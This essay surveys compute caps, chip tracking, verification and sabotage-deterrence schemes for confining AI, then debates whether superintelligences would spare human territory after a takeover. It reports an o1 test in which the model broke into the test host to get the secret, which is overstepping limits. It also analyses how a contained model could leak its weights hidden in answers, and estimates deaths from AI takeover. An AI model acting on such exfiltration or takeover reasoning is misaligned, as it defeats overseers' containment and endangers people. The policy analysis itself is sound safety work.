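OpenAI and Anthropic ran the test environments that failed in 2026 and set the rules for them. Governments could instead decide where powerful AI may run, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 set out how. All of them regulate chips more than software, because software can be sent across a border in seconds, while the best AI chips come from a handful of factories and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

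### One ceiling for the whole planet

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a worldwide ceiling on computation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, first argued for one in a 2023 essay. He would require companies to report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Governments would ban any model that exceeds 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ a second. The proposal limits speed because a system that works much faster than people is hard to supervise even if it is no more intelligent.

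As of March 2025, no known model had reached 10²⁷ operations. The 100-megawatt data center in NVIDIA's example could perform that many in 17 days at peak speed. That speed is seven times what the second ceiling allows.

Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including the training of any other model that supplied its data. A distilled model's total therefore includes the total of the large model it learned from, so developers can't use distillation to stay under the ceiling. Trial versions that people look at and discard do not count.

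Below the ceiling, the rules depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Strong" intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
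| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over either ceiling | Forbidden | Forbidden |

AlphaFold and GPT-4 both belong in RT-1, AlphaFold for its intelligence and GPT-4 for its generality. The AI agents of late 2026, which work alone for a day or more on many kinds of task, would probably be in RT-3.

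Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Phones already have hardware that accepts only approved software and locks the phone if it is stolen, and Aguirre wants something similar for AI chips. A chip could be made to connect only to chips on a set list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set amount of work unless a remote "governor" renewed its license. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but several parties could share the role. Large clusters would need this permission regularly, so an operator who lost it could not simply keep running them.

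Aguirre would begin with a US order to halt training runs above the ceiling and follow it with a treaty that includes China. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would then oversee the limits and could lower the ceiling as training methods improved.

A stricter version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling, and would require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors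 could also demand to see places where they suspected hidden chips.

The numbers are reasonably consistent. At peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an unregistered cluster just under the limit would pass 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. At the speeds real training achieves, reaching 10²⁴ would probably take closer to five years.

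The treaty would also ban some research, because a better training method can improve AI as much as more chips can. Its drafters accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that it would give authoritarian governments some opportunities, though they think the present course gives them more.

Both schemes treat the whole Earth as a lower zone and ban superintelligence everywhere, at least until governments agree that it is safe. This avoids the problem of exports, since there is no superintelligence to produce them, but it leaves people who want superintelligence with nowhere to go.

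### Sites that rivals can inspect

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, comes closer to zoning. The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and nobody builds a superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

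Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through satellite images and sales records. The project expects to find 98.5% of all chips this way. The chips are then moved to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Companies still train and sell models, but only at these sites and only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together.

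In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the greatest human minds. By then AI is making the economy grow so fast that the growth could upset the balance between the two powers, so they confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones, which every party monitors.

The whitesites are also designed to keep the models from getting out. Guards search people for USB drives as they leave, AI systems from rival companies and countries watch everything the models do, and the network connection is so slow that a model's parameters would take decades to transmit. Such a slow connection is difficult to combine with wide public use. If a million people are reading answers at once, each receiving 200 characters a second, the site sends out 200 megabytes a second. That is enough to transmit a two-trillion-parameter model in under three hours, if the model could hide its parameters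 in the answers and somebody collected the pieces. The site would therefore have to check the content of what it sends as well as the amount.

Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of these measures would contain a true superintelligence. Plan A uses the sites to confine AIs at the level of human geniuses while they work on alignment, and from 2040 it relies on the results of that work.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, questions whether the two governments could run such a system, because the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths. The United States would need China's ability to direct companies and construction, and China would need the American habits of independent auditing and truthful disclosure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario settles little in advance. On this view, the two countries have agreed on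 how to monitor each other's research but not on where the boundary is, so their presidents bargain and threaten over each new danger.

### What a chip's reply can prove

To keep chips at licensed sites, inspectors need to know where they are. Aguirre describes a method that relies on the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends it a fresh message, the chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. If the reply takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

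d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A reply in 4 milliseconds places the chip within 600 kilometers. A chip in Beijing cannot answer a server in Frankfurt, about 7,800 kilometers away, in less than 52 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but nothing can make it seem nearer. With several servers, inspectors can narrow down the location.

The uncertainty is still large, because each millisecond of delay that might have come from the chip or the network rather than from distance adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance. The test can therefore show that a chip is in Germany rather than China, but it can hardly show that the chip is in a licensed building rather than a warehouse across town. To confirm the building, inspectors would need to have a trusted device inside it or visit it themselves.

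The reply also proves only that something holding the key was nearby. A well-equipped attacker can extract the key from present chips, and could then use a device in Frankfurt to send the replies while the chip ran in Beijing. Even a genuine reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom, and a customer on another continent can use a chip that never leaves its approved site.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The government had already tried a simpler form of zoning, by country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a rule that gave 18 countries unrestricted access to the best AI chips, effectively barred China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and put conditions on everyone else. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw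 the rule, which was about to take effect.

Smuggling shows how badly rules about location can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Plan A's figure of 98.5% could still hold, because it measures something different. A chip that crossed a border illegally can still be in a large, visible data center, and under Plan A the Chinese government would have promised to declare it.

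But 1.5% of China's computing power is still a lot of chips. If a third of that power equals 660,000 H100s, 1.5% equals about 30,000. At peak speed, those could perform 10²⁷ operations, Aguirre's entire ceiling, in about a year. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret program of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

### Checking the work inside

A registered site can still break the rules, for instance by training a forbidden model on chips meant for answering customers' questions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how rivals could check for this without seeing everything. Devices on the site's network cables record its traffic, and the operator commits to the record in a way it can't later alter. Inspectors then choose random samples and test them on computers with no outside connection, partly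 by rerunning the computation. If the declared program doesn't produce the recorded output, the operator has to explain the mismatch.

Inspectors need to test only a few samples, because the operator can't know which ones they will pick. If 1% of a site's recorded work breaks the rules, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An operator who does less forbidden work is harder to catch but also makes slower progress.

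Most of this equipment is still under development. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on the small group of engineers working on it, and Astral Codex Ten expects the tools for Plan A to take one or two years. In the December 2026 post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes that a treaty signed today would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. He adds that better tools would let the data centers switch back on, making a treaty cheaper and so more likely.

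The method suits large fixed sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University study of what kinds of AI agreements states could verify, warns that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political obstacles. Governments may let foreign inspectors count chips in a warehouse, but they are less likely to let them examine the inside of missiles.

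### Enforcement by sabotage

States could also enforce a limit without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks on the site's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. The threat should deter every state from trying. The paper suggests building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

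Nuclear deterrence, which the name recalls, threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Here a state has to strike first, based on its own guess about what somebody else's computers are about to achieve. Critics doubt that spies can observe this well enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid, and that intelligence agencies would notice 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be real. Research spread over many small sites, or a breakthrough in software, might raise no alarm.

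Plan A tries to make the same threat less dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview from 80,000 Hours, gives some of Kokotajlo's examples. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers. Or the United States could build some of its data centers in Mongolia and China could build some in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The treaty names the targets in advance, so neither side has to guess what they are. But destroying the chips would not destroy copies of the models elsewhere or erase what researchers had learned.

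### A ceiling that sinks

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as people find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of eight every two years. The table applies this rate to Aguirre's ceiling.

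| Years after the cap begins | A run at the 10²⁷ cap matches a first-year run of | Cap that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10²² |

Inspectors can cope with the first two years by lowering the cap, but after six years they would have to lower it almost to the level where the Scher treaty starts. That treaty has the same problem with clusters too small to require registration. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to register, perform 5 × 10²³ operations in a year at peak speed. After six years of such progress, that run would match a first-year run of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

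Aguirre expects limits on computation to become less effective as algorithms improve. He cites an older finding that the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and grants that at such a rate a cap on the most capable systems "would not be a useful one for very long." Governments might then have to regulate models by their abilities, which are much harder to measure than computing operations.

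These projections probably overstate the pace under a cap, because researchers found their improvements while they had ever more chips to experiment on. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A guessed that about 90% of progress depends on scale. If that is even roughly right, a cap on computation would also slow the search for ways around the cap.

Another participant thought that researchers would still find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so he wanted governments to restrict publication, as they do for nuclear weapons. Plan A instead makes all AI research public so that everyone can see what others are doing, though it also tries to slow the discovery of better methods.

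Secrecy would still leave an efficient method with the two governments best able to cheat. If Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the method as soon as anybody found it, and each could then run it in secret on a few hidden chips. The participant who wanted secrecy accepted this risk and still preferred secrecy to publication, which would spread the method to everyone, because they thought any delay was better than none.

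Meanwhile, the number of chips to count keeps growing. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued until mid-2029, when the deal in Plan A would be taking shape, each quarter's sales would add 16 times as much computing power as in mid-2026.

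### Files that ignore the border

Limits on chips cannot recall a finished model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Within a year, then, anyone may be able to download a model that can do what a licensed site can do today, unless the rules stop its developers from training or publishing it.

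Once other people have copies of a model, the location of its makers no longer matters. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can run it, and chips made without locks can run it without a governor renewing a license. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, adds that users can generally remove a released model's safeguards, and Aguirre would not exempt open models from his safety rules.

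A worldwide cap on training helps confine advanced AI to licensed sites, because people cannot download a model that was never trained. A cap in a single country does not help, since its residents can still download models published elsewhere. The American rule on chip exports also restricted the export of parameters for the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover published models.

### The example of nuclear-free zones

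Governments have used treaties to keep a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons, out of whole regions. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, bans them from Latin America and the Caribbean, and all 33 countries there have joined it. Similar treaties cover the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia.

Inspectors can check these zones because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant. A country that knows how to build a bomb still can't build one without the material. Aguirre compares chips with enriched uranium for this reason, and notes that chips have the advantage that engineers can build locks into them.

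The comparison with nuclear-free zones holds for training but not for the trained model. Eight kilograms of plutonium make one bomb, whereas a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train can be copied onto a thousand disks within a day. Inspectors enforcing a similar zone for AI would have to find models that anyone could copy.

A nuclear-free zone does not stop missiles fired from outside it. The Latin American treaty therefore has a protocol in which nuclear-armed states promise not to use their weapons against the treaty's members. All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have ratified the protocol. A country that banned large AI systems from its territory would need similar promises from other states about systems that act there over a network, and somebody able to tell when a state had broken its promise.

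### What the supporters answer

Supporters of licensed sites think critics exaggerate how easy it would be to hide. Training a frontier model still takes an enormous building. Epoch AI finds such sites through company announcements, building permits and grid-connection applications, then confirms them with satellite images, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. Epoch estimates their size from features such as cooling equipment and substations. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) shows the 96 large sites that Epoch was tracking in November, 76 of them in operation. If a research group can do this from outside, two governments with spies and inspectors should do better. This argument is strong for sites of hundreds of megawatts, but it hardly applies to 30,000 chips in ordinary-looking buildings, and the share of dangerous work that needs a large site will fall as methods improve.

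Supporters of such limits also deny that the checks would require a police state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to readers who had called Plan A a "global panopticon". Aguirre's version would place duties on a handful of large companies, and most people who buy computers would notice nothing. One reader was more worried about the enforcers, and imagined US immigration agents with a bigger budget and orders to hunt for illegal data centers. Another replied that such agents could do their job by closing the building and sending everyone home. That is true while illegal data centers are large, but if a dangerous model could run on a few chips in a spare room, the agents would have to search people's homes.

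The most important reply from supporters of limits is that a limit can be worth having even if it doesn't last forever. Aguirre argues that rushing is riskier than waiting because a disaster would be permanent, while people who wait will still get the benefits later if superintelligence can be safe. He admits that waiting would also delay cures for diseases, and calls this "a real cost."

Astral Codex Ten also gives reasons not to wait too long. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible during the delay, and at some point the added danger from them outweighs the reduced danger from AI. Arms agreements also break down. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a treaty on AI had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only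 an 8% chance of lasting fifty. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

Political interest in a delay has grown since Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments toward a slowdown. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses those commitments. Plan A would use most of such a delay to have billions of genius-level AIs work on alignment inside the whitesites, so the sites would have to contain those systems for about ten years before anyone knew whether they could be trusted.

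## Would superintelligences respect territory left to humans?

A territory for humans would have to last for as long as anyone wanted to live there, much longer than Plan A's sites. No government could police the superintelligences around it, so its border would depend on them. They might respect it to keep an agreement, because they cared a little about the residents, or because they had no use for the land.

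### A cosmos divided by distance

The most detailed scheme for an agreement is in *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay. It distinguishes two kinds of human values. Mundane values, such as raising children or protecting a holy city, concern people and places near Earth and can be satisfied with modest resources. Exotic values, such as maximizing the total wellbeing in the universe, can use the resources of every galaxy, and the location of those resources doesn't matter. If the region around Earth goes to mundane values and the rest goes to exotic values, each kind is about 99% satisfied.

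The author imagines ten levels, arranged in shells around Earth:

| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Present-day life without atrocities such as extreme poverty and factory farming |
| 1 | Better government, science and cooperation |
| 2 | People who live for centuries |
| 3 | Material abundance |
| 4 | Biological bodies that people can redesign |
| 5 | Mechanical bodies as well |
| 6 | Humanlike minds in simulated worlds |
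| 7 | Nonhuman minds that pursue things people care about, such as scientific discovery |
| 8 | Beings in the best possible states of welfare |
| 9 | Whatever arrangement of matter best satisfies idealized values, perhaps with nobody there to experience it |

The author favors this outcome but gives it only about a 5% chance, after multiplying rough probabilities for four premises:

- *Efficient allocation* (75%): resources go to the values that want them most.
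- *Value composition* (50%): mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place.
- *Resource compatibility* (45%): the two kinds of values still want different resources at that point.
- *Persistence* (30%): the division lasts.

A small bargaining example shows why both sides might agree. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and y the share of distant resources. Each side cares 100 times as much about its preferred kind:

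mundane side's score = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic side's score = x + 100y

If the two sides split everything equally, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100, a gain of 49.5. Two standard bargaining rules lead to the second division. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

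The example assumes that if talks fail, each side still gets half. If the exotic side could instead take everything, it would score 101, so it would reject a deal worth 100 unless fighting would lower its score by more than one point or carry more than about a 1% risk of losing everything. One commenter on the essay expected a real war over values to end with one winner taking all. The assumption that the two sides have comparable influence therefore matters most to the weaker side, which would be humans if they faced superintelligences.

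The scheme also divides the cosmos among parties with different values without limiting how powerful each party may be. A superintelligence that valued traditional human life could live on Earth and run it without violating the agreement. The mundane side might even need one, because the author expects that side to fortify Earth against the other. The agreement would limit power on Earth only if the residents' values included living without superintelligences and the other parties accepted that as a condition. Even then, a resident with ordinary tastes might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and so create an agent that tried to acquire the distant galaxies too.

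### The price of Earth's sunlight

People who expect no agreement sometimes argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone anyway, because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), calculates what leaving it alone would cost. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is

πR² / 4πd² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

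where R is Earth's radius (6.4 million meters) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion meters). A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of its income by leaving a gap for Earth. For Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire then worth $170 billion, the same share was $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger for that reason.

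The argument has five premises:

1. A superintelligence can collect nearly all of the Sun's output.
2. At least one superintelligence wants as much energy as it can get.
3. Leaving a gap costs it something, however little.
4. It doesn't care whether Earth gets any light.
5. Nobody can pay it or force it to leave the gap.

Some people hope for superintelligences that are content with a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test and started a new copy of the program, set to print the secret it was looking for. Even a lazy superintelligence might build tireless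 ones to work for it, since that could take the least effort.

Trade looks like a way around the fifth premise. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

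The law of comparative advantage shows that trading with a neighbor can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If a machine that matches a brain needs 140 watts, the low estimate for Rubin chips, that much power could run about 150,000 of them for every person alive. For trade to be the better choice, humans would have to offer something worth more than the work those machines could do.

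Yudkowsky directs the argument only at people who think the size of the solar system makes alignment unnecessary. A superintelligence that cared about people would protect them even in a small solar system. Human bodies use only about 800 gigawatts in total, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Most of the debate is about the fourth premise. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the case for pessimism in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would use the Sun and the biosphere for energy. It would also have a reason to remove humans even if their land were worthless, because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

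Paul Christiano replied that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment and helping strangers. He thought preferences form in messy ways, so an AI might easily end up with slight concern for the civilization that created it. But he still saw about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. He worried most about war between AIs, because a few days' delay to spare humans would hardly matter to a united AI civilization, but an AI at war might lose because of it.

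Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made more detailed estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thought that if misaligned AIs took over, there was roughly an 85% chance they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared about humans or because someone else would reward them for it. He saw about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or locked in an industrial race. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that wanted to harm people, he estimated a 25% chance of extinction and expected about half of all people to die. In later comments he became somewhat more pessimistic about deaths from industrial growth.

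One commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will just buy peaches, rather than spend 1% of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a living Earth to an empty one and still prefer one more galaxy to either. Greenblatt answered that some kinds of concern don't work this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

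Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI's other preferences would distort any slight concern for people. Humans who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them too. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might hold people forever to the moral standards of the 2020s. They consider even a small enclosure of happy humans a narrow and unlikely outcome.

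Nobody can settle by observation whether superintelligences would respect human territory, because humans are the only example of a species with that much power over others, and their record is mixed. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth. A superintelligence with just enough concern to keep people alive could therefore scan their brains and take the planet. To leave them their territory, it would have to care specifically about what they wanted, as well as whether they survived.

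### Payment and judgment by others

An alien civilization or another superintelligence might reward an AI for leaving humans alone, so humans might not have to offer anything in return for Earth themselves. Some writers extend this to acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Christiano gives the example of a civilization that keeps control of its AIs, simulates other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really defeated its makers could not be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation.

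Because sparing Earth is so cheap, a small suspicion might be enough. Let q be the AI's probability that it is being tested, r the share of resources it would get for passing, and c the share it gives up by sparing Earth if the situation is real. It gains by sparing Earth if

q × r > (1 − q) × c

If c is the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that Yudkowsky calculated and r is one millionth, any q above about 1 in 2,200 is enough.

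This reasoning covers only judges who want Earth left alone. Others might reward the AI for something else, and the AI would have to weigh them all. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought that stored copies of people would appeal to more buyers than a living planet, because zookeepers and curious scientists could want them as well as altruists. Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he is skeptical of arguments that rely on unusual decision theory, and a participant in the same discussion called help from aliens a last resort.

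The fear that humans would build a rival is easier to answer. The researcher Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with Christiano, pointed out that a superintelligence would have the resources for several AI police officers per human. This makes it safer for the superintelligence to let people live, but the residents would then be surrounded by superintelligences, much like the people of Old Earth under the Sysop.

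### What could make a border last?

A promise is the simplest basis for a border. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that an AI in control of resources might bind itself more credibly than people can, but also warns that a party whose values change may try to take back what it gave up. The essay's "near future" lasts a million years. If the risk of failure is constant, a border has at least an even chance of lasting that long only if the risk is no more than about 1 in 1.4 million per year. The residents would also have to trust a promise from a mind they can't understand. Giving humans the whole cosmos for a fixed period would be worse, because everyone would know in advance when the superintelligences would take over.

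Even if outside powers broke their promises to respect a border, it could hold if defense took far fewer resources than attack. The advantage defenders need depends on how badly the attacker wants the land. If the inner region has 1% of all resources and the outer powers attack with everything they have, its defenses must be able to hold off 99 times its own resources. But a power that wants the land only for its resources won't use up more than it would gain, so the residents only have to make conquest consume more than that. An attacker that wants a particular place, such as Jerusalem, or that hates the residents may keep attacking whatever its losses.

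Distance helps remote settlements because an attacker needs a long time to reach them, but it doesn't help Earth, where the superintelligences would probably start. People also couldn't design or operate defenses against a superintelligence without help from an equally capable system, so they would have to trust that system instead.

Self-interest might restrain the strong even where the weak cannot defend themselves. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi notes that Alaska has about $1 trillion in property outside federal ownership and asks why the other 49 states don't seize it. They could change the law to allow it, but then people everywhere would fear being next and stop working and investing. AIs that robbed humans would create the same fear among themselves. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *48*, Assadi argues that people should therefore give AIs property rights, so that AIs come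 to rely on the system that protects humans.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that current law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though both would be better off at peace. If AIs could own property, make contracts, and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades, and the prospect of future trades would give both a reason to keep the peace.

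Trade gives AIs less reason to respect human territory as they come to need people less. Suppose trade with humans is worth one unit a year to an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year. All future trade is then worth about 100 units, so the AI does better to keep trading as long as seizing everything would bring it less than 100. If it learns to make the same goods for itself, trade is worth nothing to it, and its only remaining reason to leave humans their territory is the fear of setting a precedent.

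*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, questions that fear too. AIs could respect one another's property and exclude humans, just as people never applied property law to the dodo. Colonial powers with strong property rights at home also took land from people of other cultures. The precedent would frighten AIs only if they saw humans as members of the same system. An AI that expects newer models to make it obsolete has some reason to see humans that way, because it may soon be in the same position, but an AI that can keep upgrading itself has less reason to do so.

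Property rights are also a weak basis for a zone because owners can sell. Superintelligences could buy the territory one house at a time, at prices each seller would gladly accept, and eventually own all of it without breaking a rule. To prevent this, the residents would have to ban sales to outsiders, and each would give up a large amount of money for the sake of the others.

### Life behind the firewall

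Even if the border held, the people inside would face other disadvantages. *Stratified Utopia* describes it as plausible that someone in Level 0 who wanted to live for centuries might have to leave home. The scheme also requires firewalls to stop information from higher levels reaching lower ones, and the paper gives three reasons for them. Without firewalls, people who want an ordinary life would find themselves in a science fiction story. Their own concerns might seem trivial beside projects that span galaxies. Minds further out could also change their values by offering trades, making arguments or just letting people know they exist.

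Distance alone would hide the outermost levels, since light from galaxies billions of light-years away takes billions of years to arrive. Nearer levels would be harder to hide. If machines surrounded the closest stars, astronomers on Earth would see the stars' visible light replaced by infrared, so hiding these levels would require leaving those stars alone or faking the night sky.

The people in the lower levels would therefore not know that the higher levels existed, and by most measures of welfare their lives would be worse. The author admits that this "seems unjust" to them and proposes "uplifting", in which people in Levels 0 to 6 would move to a higher level when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. Those who believe death should be final would stay dead. Alternatively, a living person could be copied, with one copy staying and the other moving.

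This would make the ignorance temporary for most people, but not voluntary. Someone would also have to work out what each dying person would endorse, which probably requires a superintelligence with access to that person's mind. The residents would then live under constant observation by the kind of mind the firewall is meant to keep out of their lives. The first generation could agree to all this and then forget it, but their children would not have agreed to it.

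### The right to leave

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) takes separation further by giving each person their own utopia. An AI called an Advocate would represent each person's interests. A few baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and using one utopia as a weapon against another. In the discussion of the proposal, Roko added a "cosmic block", which would stop chosen utopias from learning that a person existed, except through a few set tests, such as whether torture was taking place.

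Thomas Cederborg objected that such rules would not stop a clever AI even if they were perfectly enforced. In his example, Bob believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate may not torture anyone, and may create only minds that consent to exist. So it creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes that he has a duty to exist and who suffers from his own thoughts. Steve would be horrified, but the Advocate has broken no rule and never left Bob's territory. Roko replied that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as capable as the Advocates, and that people who live far apart have fewer conflicts, but he conceded that he had no fully satisfactory answer.

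To deal with the victims of such arrangements, Roko turned to the blogger Scott Alexander's Archipelago, an imaginary federation of communities with a minimal central government. Every child there must take a class about the other communities and learn how to ask to leave. The cosmic block and the firewalls would keep people from learning about the higher levels, so they could not ask to go there even if nobody would stop them.

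Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, treats this conflict as a problem of design. A meta-utopia is the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a world made up of many different communities, each following its own vision of a good life. Ramsahoye classifies possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders:

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
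|---|---|---|
| Cultures preserve themselves | Enclosure: communities last, but nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: communities last, and people can move between them |
| Cultures don't preserve themselves | Collapse: communities lose their identity, and no outside influence can revive them | Takeover: one culture replaces the others |

In his part of the article, Aaron Aggarwal describes a "symmetry problem" between enclosure and takeover. A community can keep out a hostile culture by closing its borders and filtering information, but the same measures trap its members, suppress dissent and prevent it from learning from others. Opening the borders undoes these harms but also removes the protection. A selective defense would solve the problem by stopping manipulation while letting honest information and people through, but Aggarwal leaves open whether one is possible.

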